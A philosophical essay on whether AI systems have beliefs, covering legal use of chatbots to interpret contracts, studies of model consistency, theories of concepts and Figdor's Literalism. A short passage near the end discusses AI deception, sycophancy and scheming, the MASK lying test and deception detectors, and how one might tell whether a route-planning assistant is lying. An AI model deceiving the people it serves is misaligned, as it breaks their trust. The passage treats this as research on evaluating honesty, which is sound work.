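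On Dennett's view, something can have beliefs without being able to interpret others. The chess program, for example, doesn't have to form any view of what its opponent believes. Davidson holds that only creatures that communicate with others can have thoughts, so anything that has thoughts can also interpret others. If Davidson is right, showing that a machine has beliefs would also show that it can understand a speaker, but on Dennett's view its ability to understand a speaker would need separate evidence.

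Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that ChatGPT has beliefs. Their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), asks the more modest question of how a machine's output can be about anything. They imagine that Lucie's bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks why this number means that she is a bad risk. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 artificial neurons with about 150,000 connections, but credit appears nowhere in the arithmetic. With other training data, the same network could have learnt to predict people's favourite films.

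Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the network. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of its causal history, in which its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. Philosophers had already given external accounts of this kind for human words and thoughts, and Cappelen and Dever want to remove from them the features that only human beings have. Davidson's account is also external, but he would not count SmartCredit as meaning anything, since it has no other beliefs and has never dealt with a borrower. Both views could be right, because the score may carry information about Lucie even if SmartCredit means nothing by it.

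An external account explains how the score can be wrong. If 550 meant only whatever the network computes, it would be right by definition. But a causal history does not always determine a single content. Suppose the old assessors marked down applicants from one district, though these applicants repaid as well as anyone else, and the network learnt to do the same. A low score might then mean "unlikely to repay", which would be false of these applicants, or "the sort of person the assessors marked down", which would be true. The bank lends on the assumption that the score predicts repayment, which favours the first reading. If so, the content comes partly from how people use the score, not only from the training.

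### The judge and the trampoline

James Snell, a contractor, installed a trampoline in the ground, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden surround. When he was sued over a child's injury, he asked his insurer, United Specialty, to cover him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. The trial judge consulted several dictionary definitions and held that the work was not landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, also found for the insurer, but did not need to decide what "landscaping" means. Alabama law makes an insurance application part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his application that he did not put up recreational or playground equipment.

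Judge Kevin Newsom joined this ruling and added an opinion about how he had struggled with the word "landscaping." Like many American judges, he gives words in a contract the meaning they have for ordinary speakers. He found no test in the dictionaries that he could accept. If landscaping had to be natural, garden lights would not count, and if its purpose had to be aesthetic, neither would regrading his own yard, which did nothing for the look of his house. Photographs of Snell's work didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why.

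His clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It replied that landscaping alters the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with paths and fences among its examples. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but answered that whether the trampoline counted depended on how broadly one defined the word, and ended with "There is no right or wrong answer."

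Newsom later decided that he should have asked only the general question, because a model, like a dictionary, is best at showing how people use words, not at applying them to particular facts. But he had been stuck on the application from the start. He already had several definitions, and ChatGPT gave him another. It fitted his own sense of how people talk better than the dictionaries did, but like a card explaining Wittgenstein's signpost, it still had to be interpreted.

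Newsom trusts the models mainly because they learn from so much ordinary writing, between 400 and 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo. He admits that the coverage is uneven. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", its answer covered only the sled, although in the American South, where his court sits, the word can also mean a knitted cap. He proposes using the answers only as "additional datapoints" beside dictionaries and context, and advises judges to try several prompts and models and publish the results.

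As Miller (2025) notes in *Extraordinary Meaning*, Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, where the dispute was whether someone is "physically restrained" when a robber keeps him still by threatening him with a gun. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's method assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption, but Bard's reply about the trampoline counts against the first.

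### How stable the answers are

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether a model's verdict changes when the question is reworded. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, with nine versions of the question for each. One version asked whether the policy covered the claimant, another asked whether it did *not* cover him, and a third reversed the order of the options. A model's verdict on a dispute should be the same in all nine versions, but it was in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models each gave the same answer to the plainest version in all 138 disputes, whatever the facts were.

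Some of the nine wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that the claimant is not covered, would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more consistent than the total suggests, since at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the 138 disputes.

Purushothama and colleagues also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. With the best wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied (R² = 0.60). They predicted the majority's verdict correctly 83 per cent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, an artist filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint ran through the floor. She claimed under a clause about a sudden flow of water. Only 17 per cent of people thought the clause covered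 her, but GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured her claim.

The other models in that study were small or lightly trained, and all 15 are now old. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested six newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on a task with a known answer. They hid a clause in each of three real contracts and asked people and models to choose which of four options matched what it provided. Ordinary readers were right 55 per cent of the time, lawyers nearly 60 per cent, and the models 88 per cent. The models mostly agreed with one another.

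Some of this success reflected what contracts usually contain, since models given only the contract's title were still right 68 per cent of the time. The models also made the same mistakes. In one dispute, a tea company had told its supplier that it would need an extra 110,000 bottles and then refused to take them. In 84 runs, a model correctly inferred that the company had to pay, but it never found the price in the hidden clause, and 81 times it chose the price stated in the contract's first section.

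The text did affect the answers, however. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models chose the original answer only 60 per cent of the time. Using a larger set of 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked the models in one session whether one party should win and in another whether its opponent should. The answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time. That is much more consistent than the older models were, though the test varied the question in only one way. The result also doesn't show that the models would be right about "landscaping", because nobody had written down whether a trampoline counts, whereas the parties had written the hidden clause.

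### Interpretation or evidence

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest, which is close to Newsom's "datapoints". Chief Justice John Roberts once said at a hearing that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would probably be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers. Each of the hundred would interpret the text, and the result would be evidence for the judge. A model's answer could be like the poll result, in which case its value depends on how well it matches what people say. A rate of 83 per cent is not very good when the losing party has to pay for a child's injuries. Or the model's answer could be like that of one of the hundred, who has read the policy and has a view about it.

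An answer can be both evidence and an interpretation. A law clerk who writes a memorandum on what "landscaping" covers is interpreting the policy, even though the judge may reject her reading and has to defend his own. To count as interpreting in the same sense, a model should give an answer that changes when the relevant words of the policy change and stays the same when only the question changes. The models that gave one answer to all 138 disputes fail this test. Those that Arbel and Hoffman tested pass it some of the time, so arguably they read the contracts, though not very reliably. The clerk can also defend her reading when the judge objects, and give it up only for a good reason. Neither study tested whether the models can do this.

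## When a new use of a word makes a new concept

A careless clerk who misreads an insurance policy has still read it. If a model misreads policies in stranger ways, we may wonder whether "reads" is the right word. The third premise of the change-of-subject objection is that a word that has lost enough of its connections expresses another concept. To assess this premise, we need to know which connections matter and how much.

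The simplest answer is that any change in what someone accepts about belief changes what she means by "believes". This is an extreme form of what philosophers call meaning holism. A small child who has just learnt to say "Daddy thinks I'm asleep" connects thinking with very little. A dog owner accepts that animals have beliefs, and a child psychologist accepts a theory about when children understand that beliefs can be false. On this view, no two of them share a concept of belief. The dog owner and the psychologist could not disagree about whether a dog believes that a cat is up the oak, because they would mean different things by "believes". The psychologist also could not find out that she had been wrong about belief, because accepting the correction would give her a new concept.

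If all of a concept's connections to other ideas help define it, then calling a machine a believer would change the concept of belief. But reading a book about what babies believe would change it too, so the premise that the concept changes is true but doesn't support the objection. Anyone who wants to defend the objection has to say that some connections matter more than others.

### Quine's doubt

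The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that we can separate the connections that belong to a word's meaning from collateral facts. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he attacked the distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean ("a vixen is a female fox") and sentences that are true because of how the world is ("vixens dig dens"). The first sentence is supposed to be true by meaning because "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so we need to explain what makes them synonyms. If we say that they must apply to the same things, "must" seems to mean "because of their meaning", which is what we were trying to explain. If we point to a dictionary, it only records that people already treat the words as synonyms. Quine also argued that we test our beliefs together, so when a prediction fails, we can give up any of the beliefs that led to it, including one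 that looked like a definition.

Definitions get revised. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who around 1950 gave "a planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a definition. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets revolving round other stars. Waismann also asked whether "time is measurable" is true by definition. The word "timepiece" suggests that it is, but "have a good time" has nothing to do with measurement, and he found no sharp line between the uses that belong to the concept and those that don't. He then imagined a world in which the number of times an hourglass runs out in a day keeps changing, and nothing else keeps a steady ratio either. It is hard to say whether time in that world would still be what we call time.

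Quine's doubt is a problem for the objection, whose first premise depends on this separation. Davidson held that believers must have a language, and Malcolm's example of the dog suggests that they need not. If Quine is right, there may be no fact about whether Davidson was describing the concept of belief or adding a theory to it.

A defender can reply that the difference is one of degree. We could fairly easily give up the claim that believers have brains if we met Rudolfo, the tax lawyer from another planet. It would be much harder to give up the claim that beliefs can be false, and we would suspect that anyone who denied it was using "belief" for something else. Quine showed that we can revise any claim, but not that every revision is equally easy. Waismann also found a use for the idea of truth by meaning. Shapiro and Roberts explain that calling a sentence true by meaning partly marks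 it as something that speakers take for granted and expect one another to take for granted. The core connections of "believes" would then be the ones a listener can rely on without asking.

This reply saves the third premise but weakens it. If connections matter by degrees, concepts also change by degrees, and in many cases we will be able to say only that a word has moved some way from its old use.

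### Whether belief is a kind like water

On a rival view, connections don't determine what some words are about. In the 1970s Putnam argued that people use "water" for whatever has the same nature as the stuff in rivers and lakes, even if they have no idea what that nature is. When educated people in 1700 thought that water was an element, they were wrong about the same stuff we call water. Putnam also imagined a distant planet where the lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition. A visitor from Earth who called it water would be mistaken, even though it had every property he associated with the word. If "belief" works this way, the third premise is false, and scientists might one day discover whether machines have beliefs.

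We can test this by imagining that surgeons open Rudolfo's skull and find nothing like a brain. Hardly anyone would conclude that he had never believed that a field goal is worth three points. We put hidden composition above appearance when deciding whether something is water, but not when deciding whether Rudolfo has beliefs. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, concludes that mental states have no hidden essence like gold's. In his view, we can often see mental states in what people do, and brain mechanisms sustain them.

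What goes on inside is still relevant. Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, describes a program that consists of one enormous table, in which a programmer with extraordinary foresight has stored a reply to every question she expects. The program might pass all our tests, but we would have no reason to trust its answer to a question she had not expected. If the surgeons found that Rudolfo contained such a table, many people would take back what they had said about him.

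Perhaps belief does have a nature, but an abstract one, such as a way of organising information that a brain, an alien organ and a program could share. Nobody has identified such a nature, and researchers looking for it would have to begin with clear cases of believers, which they would pick out by the familiar connections. Shapiro and Roberts also object that how we classify things depends on our purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A court and a robotics laboratory may likewise have good reasons to count different things as believers, and it isn't obvious that science should choose between their classifications.

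### Open texture

Waismann thought that a concept could also fail to determine whether it applies to a new case. In a 1945 article, he imagined going next door to check that a cat is there. He sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether to call this a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann called this feature of words open texture, and he believed that most of our empirical concepts have it.

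Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. We can't prepare for cases like the gigantic cat in the same way, because we don't know in advance which ones will arise.

Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually brought it up. When doctors learnt to transfer embryos, three different women could fill these roles, and it became pointless to ask which of them was the "real" mother. People can respond to such unexpected cases by deciding whether the existing word applies to them, letting the word have several senses, or coining terms such as "gestational mother".

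Something similar may have happened to "believes". Until recently, anything that could discuss a bridge closure could also see bridges, cross them and remember doing so. A language model can discuss the closure but has never been near a bridge. If past use of the word doesn't settle whether such a thing has beliefs, then calling it a believer doesn't change the subject, just as it didn't with Putnam's robot Oscar. This defence doesn't cover every machine, because past use did settle that lamp-posts have no beliefs, and probably that the bank's lending program has none.

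### Understanding as a cluster

Sloman, then at the University of Sussex, thought the ordinary concept of understanding was a cluster of abilities that different people, animals and machines have in different combinations. He listed about a dozen conditions for using symbols with understanding, and argued that even a simple computer meets several of them. A symbol in its program can cause it to act on a particular place in its memory, which is a primitive way of referring to something. The computer can count the items in a list by going through a fixed series of symbols, much as a young child does with memorised number words. More elaborate programs can detect that two stored descriptions conflict and determine which to reject.

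In Sloman's view, the most important shortcoming of the computers of 1985 was that nothing they stored mattered to them. For something to matter to a machine, it would need desires and preferences that had developed through its own experience. He thought a machine without them could understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but that nobody should put it in charge of children. He considered it pointless to ask whether such a machine "really" understood, because the ordinary word "understand" is not precise enough to settle the question.

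Sloman also writes that different combinations of his conditions define different concepts of understanding. Taken literally, this supports the objection, since "understands" would then express one concept when we say it of a child and another when we say it of a computer. What García Rodríguez calls the No-Core view avoids this result. On this view, there is one concept with an open-ended list of features, and anything that has some of them falls under it. Human beings are the typical cases because they have all or nearly all of the features. But this makes it too easy to qualify. If one feature is enough, a thermostat that responds to temperature arguably counts as a believer. If a thing needs several, or the right ones, we must again decide which connections matter most.

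### Figdor's four readings

Scientists have already extended mental words a long way. In peer-reviewed journals they write that fruit flies and plants make decisions, and that neurons have preferences. The philosopher Carrie Figdor wrote a book about such statements, *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Figdor, in *1. The Problem*, a blog post about the book, asks how we should interpret them. There are four possibilities:

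- **Nonsense:** the statement breaks the rules for using the word and says nothing. Figdor attributes this reading to Bennett and Hacker.
- **Metaphor:** the statement has a meaning, but the writer does not intend it literally.
- **Technical sense:** the writer means it literally, but the word refers to a different property from the one it refers to in people.
- **Literal extension:** the word refers to the same property in flies as in people.

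The change-of-subject objection is closest to the third reading. Figdor defends the fourth, which she calls Literalism. Literalism is a view about what the statements mean, so a Literalist can accept that some of them are false.

Her main evidence comes from mathematical models. One of them, the drift-diffusion model, describes quick choices between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. Evidence builds up in a running total that starts at 0. The total changes at an average rate v, with random noise added, and the person answers "right" when it reaches +a or "left" when it reaches −a. If the dots are in fact moving right, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

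chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

average time to answer = (a / v) × tanh(av).

With v and a both at 1, the person is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If the dots are harder to see and v falls to 0.5, she is right 73 per cent of the time and takes 0.92 units. She can get back to 88 per cent if she waits for more evidence, which raises a to 2, but she then takes 3.05 units.

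In 2014 DasGupta and colleagues fitted this model to fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of an odour. The flies were slower and less accurate when the concentrations were similar, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutated FoxP gene took longer to decide but were about as accurate. Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, points out that scientists can't choose whether their data fit a model. If the model describes decisions in students, we need a reason to say that it describes something else in flies.

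Figdor then tries to eliminate the other three readings. She answers the charge of nonsense by saying that the rules for using mental words have changed, and that the models are now part of the evidence for applying them. She argues that the metaphor reading assumes what it should prove, that the words have a core meaning that only human beings satisfy. She treats the technical reading as the strongest competitor in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*. On one version of it, "decides" refers only to behaviour when applied to flies, but then we need a principled reason for not saying the same about people. On the other version, flies have a weaker form of deciding. Figdor compares this to saying that the mantis shrimp has an inferior kind of vision because it sees so differently from us.

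An argument by elimination works only if it considers every option, and García Rodríguez offered the No-Core view as one that Figdor had missed. She answered that it was compatible with Literalism, but wondered whether "less typical" was another way of saying "attenuated". In *Reply to Figdor* (2020) he denies this, on the ground that a cucumber is a less typical fruit than an apple but not a lesser one. The example is less helpful than it looks, because "fruit" may well have two senses, a botanical one that includes cucumbers and a culinary one that usually doesn't.

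### Drayson's criticism and Figdor's reply

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that a model can fit two things that differ in nature. Engineers use equations for the flow of liquids to predict the flow of cars. Traffic density and speed vary together much as they do in a liquid, but nobody infers that traffic is liquid. Drayson also cites contrary evidence. In psychologists' more detailed models of human decisions, a person formulates a problem, recalls the available options, picks a strategy and uses it to compare them. These models have not been fitted to fruit flies, which lack the necessary abilities.

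Figdor answered Drayson and two other critics in *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020) and concluded that their criticisms had left her position stronger. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, quotes a reply of hers from that year. She says the model captures the pattern of behaviour from which we already infer that people are deciding, so we can use it as a criterion elsewhere. Fitting the model "does not prove fruit flies make decisions", but she considers it excellent evidence that they do. This is a fair answer to the traffic example, because we never concluded that something was a liquid just from the way its density varied with its speed. It is less convincing as an account of how we tell that people are deciding, because nobody measured Ruth's speed and accuracy to find out whether she had decided about the job in Leeds.

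Gamboa doubts that a good fit is strong evidence. Some models summarise behaviour without describing the process that produces it, and philosophers have no agreed way of telling these apart from models that do describe it. Even a model that describes a process can fit data that a different process produced.

In *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's book, Smortchkova suggests that the concept may have changed before anyone applied it to flies. The drift-diffusion model was already very abstract when psychologists used it for human beings. A decision in this model may take less than a second, and the chooser doesn't have to think up alternatives or answer for the choice afterwards. If so, "decides" may have the same sense for students and flies, but that sense is a technical one. The same may be true of "belief" in the theory that Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff discuss, in which every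 organism, from cells to humans, infers the causes of its sensations from "prior beliefs". Humans have prior beliefs in this sense as well as beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Scientists also differ in how they use "decide". Brembs (2024) recalls asking the neuroscientist John Krakauer whether people decide which foot to start walking with. Krakauer said that they don't, because decisions happen for reasons.

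Drayson's last criticism bears most directly on the third premise. Figdor says that our mental concepts are changing radically, from human-centred to more general. Drayson replies that even if flies do make decisions, we may only have discovered that there are more decision-makers than we thought. Philosophers' theories of mind have long allowed for minds in octopuses and Martians, so she sees little evidence that the old concepts were restricted to human beings. She seems right that finding more decision-makers doesn't by itself give us a new concept. Even if Figdor is right about the change, it doesn't help the objector much. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor compares it to what happened to the concept of water when chemists found out what water was, and the chemists were still talking about water after that discovery.

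### From flies to machines

Figdor limited her argument to living things, so as it stands it does not apply to machines. She calls this limit empirical rather than conceptual, and says that advances in artificial intelligence may remove it.

A programmer can write the drift-diffusion model in about ten lines. The program adds random numbers to a total until the total passes a threshold, and then prints "left" or "right". It fits the model perfectly because it was written to implement it. If a good fit were enough for deciding, this program would decide. With flies, the fit was a discovery, and there was other evidence too. Flies share distant ancestors with people, as programs do not, and the gene that slowed the mutant flies belongs to a family that is also linked to speech disorders in humans.

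A language model is a better case than the ten-line program because nobody wrote a theory of belief or decision into it. Smolin and Wilder therefore discovered something about the model when they found that a single number could predict how it would estimate and bet on a patient's illness. Figdor could use their result much as she uses the flies. But Gamboa's warning applies to it too, especially because the model learnt from text by people who estimate and bet. A fitted curve therefore shows too few of the connections to establish on its own that the model believes something.

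### Testing for two senses

Linguists can test whether a word has one sense or two by using it once to cover both cases. "Ana ran a marathon and a bath" sounds like a joke because "ran" has to mean both covering a distance on foot and letting water into a tub. "Ana believes the bridge is closed, and so does the navigation system" doesn't sound like a joke. Since "so does" carries over whatever "believes" meant in the first half, the sentence seems to use the word in a single sense.

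If the sentence about the navigation system passes the test, that is some evidence against the claim that "believes" has changed its meaning, but it doesn't follow that the system has beliefs. "Ana believes the bridge is closed, and so does the lamp-post" isn't a pun either. We understand the claim about the lamp-post, and it is false. Searle, who thought it false that thermostats have beliefs, could therefore accept the result.

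The evidence is also rather weak. A sentence that sounds like a pun is fairly good evidence that a word has two senses, but one that sounds normal is much weaker evidence that the word has only one. The speakers may be pretending. "Emma is asleep, and so is her doll" sounds normal in a nursery, although nobody there thinks that dolls sleep. The word may also have two closely related senses. "This book is heavy and badly argued" sounds normal, although the paper is heavy and the text is badly argued. A technical sense of "believes" that stayed close to the ordinary one might go unnoticed in the same way.

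Another test is whether we can assert a sentence in one sense of a word and deny it in another. A village may have a river bank but no bank that holds money. The test is less reliable when the denial contains "really", because "really" can signal a stricter use of the same sense. A man who says that the fridge is empty, but not really empty because there is some mustard in it, is using one sense of "empty" and applying it more strictly the second time. So although "The navigation system believes the bridge is closed, but it doesn't really believe it" seems acceptable, that doesn't by itself show that "believe" has two senses.

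These tests show how sentences sound to speakers of the language, but they can't show what a listener may infer. "The managers decided to refuse him, and so did the program" sounds normal, but the applicant who hears it may look for a second set of reasons that does not exist.

### "Computer", "memory" and "fly"

In 1950, observatories and aircraft laboratories still employed people, many of them women, as computers to do calculations. Calling the machines computers was at first a literal extension of the word. Later the human job disappeared, and people stopped thinking of a computer as something a person could be. The sentence "My grandmother was a computer, and so is this laptop" now sounds like a joke, but in 1950 it would have been closer to a plain statement. The concept changed only years after the new use began, and no exact date can be given for the change.

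"Memory", by contrast, acquired a second sense when engineers used it of machines, and people learnt which of the old inferences to drop. Hartree had warned that the word would mislead people, and Turing's 1950 paper uses "store" instead. "Memory" became the usual term anyway, and it did little harm. A shopper who hears that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory doesn't wonder whether it remembers its last owner. If he did ask, the salesman would tell him that the word didn't mean that.

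When people began to say that machines fly, they had to drop little of what the word had implied. Someone who read in 1909 that a machine had flown across the Channel might have imagined flapping wings, but he would have been right about the main thing, that it had crossed through the air.

These histories suggest a standard for the third premise. A new use of a word expresses a new concept if a listener who draws the old inferences has misunderstood the speaker, and not just been misinformed. Suppose a passenger hears that the navigation system believes the bridge is closed, and asks how it knows, whether it could be wrong, and which way it will send them instead. If the system reads closure notices and changes its routes accordingly, these are sensible questions with true answers, and there is little reason to speak of a new concept. The bank's applicant, by contrast, asks why the program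 gave his hardship so little weight. If the employee replies that she only meant his score was over the limit, she was using "decided" in another sense. If she insists that the program did consider his hardship, she means the word as he does, and what she says is false.

The standard works only if speakers broadly agree about which inferences to draw. They agree about memory in laptops. But many users of chatbots have never had to say what they would infer, and different users would give different answers.

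### How people now describe AI

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). They sorted the capacities into three groups according to which ratings tended to go together. The average rating was 4.60 for the group they called cognitive, 1.75 for the emotional group and 1.12 for the physiological group, which includes feeling tired. So people don't apply mental words to these systems indiscriminately.

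The survey's grouping of capacities is awkward for the view that the words keep their connections. "Knowing things", "remembering things" and "reasoning about things" were in the cognitive group, while "holding beliefs", "having thoughts" and "having intentions" were in the emotional group, whose average was close to the bottom of the scale. Cappelen and Dever argue that whatever knows something also believes it. Many respondents apparently did not extend that inference to language models, though group averages don't show how any one capacity scored.

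An objector can take this as a sign that "know" has already changed its meaning, so that a model knows things roughly as an encyclopedia contains them. But some people may take "holding beliefs" to mean having religious or political convictions, and deny that a model has any, without denying that it takes Paris to be the capital of France. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or what a rating of 5 for "knowing things" means. One person may give a 5 because they think the model has a fair amount of knowledge in the ordinary sense, and another because they think it has a great deal in some reduced sense.

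Most participants had first watched one of three videos, each about five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The rest saw no video. Those who saw the companion version gave the cognitive capacities an average rating of 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and the emotional capacities 2.15, compared with 1.62. The models were the same for all the groups. The companion video may have persuaded viewers that the models could do more than they had thought, in which case the viewers were still using the old concepts. Or it may have made them more willing to use words like "know" loosely, which would also have raised the averages.

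## Weaker concepts of belief, and whether they keep the topic

Some people who ascribe beliefs to machines admit that the word has changed its meaning. They say that "believes" means less when we apply it to a navigation system than when we apply it to Ana, but that the weaker meaning is still useful. If they are right, the objection is correct that the meaning changes, but this is no reason to stop using the word for machines.

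Dennett took this view in his debate with Bennett and Hacker, who quote him. He agreed that parts of brains don't have "fully-fledged belief". But he thought it an empirical fact that they do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and believing, and that the likeness justifies stretching the words to cover them. He thought a region of someone's brain can "sort of believe" that the door in front of them is open, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Such attenuated belief lacks some of the usual connections. He would apply the same words to computers.

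Dennett defended attenuated belief by pointing to its use in science. He said that researchers who treat parts of the brain as rational agents have found hypotheses to test and broken very complicated processes into parts they can understand. In *Brainstorms*, he had already answered the objection that this puts smaller minds inside the mind and so explains nothing. If we say that a woman recognises a face because something in her head recognises it, we have made no progress. But we can divide the job among parts that do simpler things, such as finding edges or comparing distances, and then divide those jobs again. Eventually we reach parts that only have to answer yes or no, and a machine can replace them. The parts at each level believe less than those above, and the parts at the bottom don't believe anything.

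Bennett and Hacker ask what we may infer if part of a brain sort of believes, for example, that the door is open. Does that part have a reason to act, or "only a sort of reason", for a sort of action? We know what to infer from ordinary beliefs. If a woman believes that the door is open and wants to leave the room, she has a reason to walk towards it, and if she also says that it is shut, something has gone wrong. Nobody has explained whether any of this holds for sort-of believing. Dennett replies "Don't ask" when people ask whether parts of the brain are real believers.

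Bennett and Hacker also doubt that the vocabulary explains much. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. In experiments, such a patient's left hand may pick out an object that he says he hasn't seen. Some neuroscientists explain this by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker reply that the real explanation, as far as it goes, is the severed connection and the different functions of the two halves. That seems right, since we can predict the same behaviour by saying that signals from one side of the visual field reach only one hemisphere. But it also suggests that "doesn't know" is harmless here, because we can explain what it means in other words.

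Bennett and Hacker accept that a child has an attenuated belief when she says "Daddy is a doctor" but points to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is. She meets some of the criteria for believing that he is a doctor and some for not believing it. A part of a brain cannot answer, point or look under a sofa for a cat, so in their view it meets none of the criteria. They add that brains "sort of believe" only in the sense that they are sort of oceans, because they have waves.

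This reply works better against ascribing belief to parts of brains than to machines. An assistant that plans routes can answer questions about a bridge and send a lorry another way, so it meets some of the criteria that the child meets. To exclude it, Bennett and Hacker have to return to their comparison with slide rules and filing cabinets. Their question about inferences is harder to avoid, but the case of the child suggests that it can be answered. If she sort of believes that her father is a doctor, we can expect her to point to his office, but not to ask him about her cough. Anyone who uses a weaker concept of belief for machines needs to say, in the same way, what we can and can't expect the machines to do.

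### Which conclusions survive

Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI assistant to plan its routes. The assistant reads a notice that a bridge is closed and sends a lorry the long way round. The bridge had reopened that morning, and the lorry arrives two hours late. The dispatcher tells the customer that the assistant believed the bridge was closed.

We will say that a system weakly believes something if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as having that belief and the goals its users have given it. The table compares what the customer may conclude about a human planner who believed the bridge was closed and about a system that weakly believed it.

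| Conclusion | Human planner | System with a weak belief |
|---|---|---|
| It will route around the bridge | follows, if the planner wants the lorry to arrive | follows, if its goal is to get the lorry there |
| It can be mistaken | follows | follows, once we have settled what the belief is about |
| It will change the route if it sees a newer notice | normally follows | needs a separate test |
| It has a reason to avoid the bridge | follows, given the same wish | only in part |
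| It would be lying if it said that the bridge was open | follows, if the planner meant to deceive | does not follow |
| It is to blame for not checking | only if checking was the planner's job | does not follow |

In the second row, the assistant was mistaken if its belief was about the bridge, but correct if it believed only that the latest notice says the bridge is closed. We could ask a human planner which she meant. With the assistant, we could leave the notice in place and show it a live picture of lorries crossing the bridge. If it then sends the next lorry across, we do better to interpret it as having a belief about the bridge.

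The fourth row partly answers Bennett and Hacker's question about reasons. When a human planner has a reason for a detour, the reason explains why she chose it and, from her point of view, counts in its favour. A weak belief can provide the explanation, if removing the notice would have changed the route. The detour also suited the goal of getting the lorry there, given what the notice said. But it doesn't follow that the assistant regards the notice as justifying anything. So we can say what is missing from a "sort of reason", and Dennett need not have refused to answer.

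Lying depends on belief, which matters for AI safety research. Smolin and Wilder point out that researchers define deception, sycophancy and scheming in terms of what a model believes and intends. MASK, a test for lying, assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and compare what it says with them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about deception, and adds that a model's beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals. Models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

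If the assistant told the customer that the bridge was open while sending every lorry round it, its words would conflict with its weak belief, and the firm would want to know. But the assistant would be lying only if it was trying to make her believe something false. It might have been completing a standard letter, or have taken her question as part of a story. To find out, we could vary what the customer already knew and see whether the assistant's answer changed in the way that would mislead her. The result would be evidence about its goals, which the weak belief doesn't provide.

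The last row doesn't follow from belief alone, even for a human. We blame the planner if it was her job to check and she could have done it but didn't. We can infer from a weak belief only that the assistant acted on an old notice. Somebody may still be to blame for that, such as a manager who never gave it access to new ones.

### McDermott's renaming test

A familiar word can make the lower rows of the table look as secure as the upper ones. The American computer scientist Drew McDermott noticed this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. McDermott thought the researcher should call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince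 himself, or anyone else, that it did some part of what understanding involves. Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name this fallacy (levon003, *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

*Truly Part of You* describes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott renamed the second symbol G1073. The program then recorded only that happiness is a G1073, which looked much more dubious. HAPPINESS was also an empty symbol, so we could rename it too, and then the program would record only that one empty symbol stood in some relation to another.

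We can apply the test to a simple route planner. Suppose its programmer has included a value called BELIEVES_CLOSED, which changes from 0 to 1 when a notice arrives that a bridge is closed. While the value is 1, the program leaves the bridge out of its routes. If we rename the value G0041, we can still say that the lorry will take the long road because G0041 is 1, and that the bridge may be open although G0041 is 1. But nobody would argue that the program must be lying if it prints "the bridge is open" while G0041 is 1, or that it should have checked before setting G0041 to 1. Those conclusions came from the word "believes", not from anything the programmer built.

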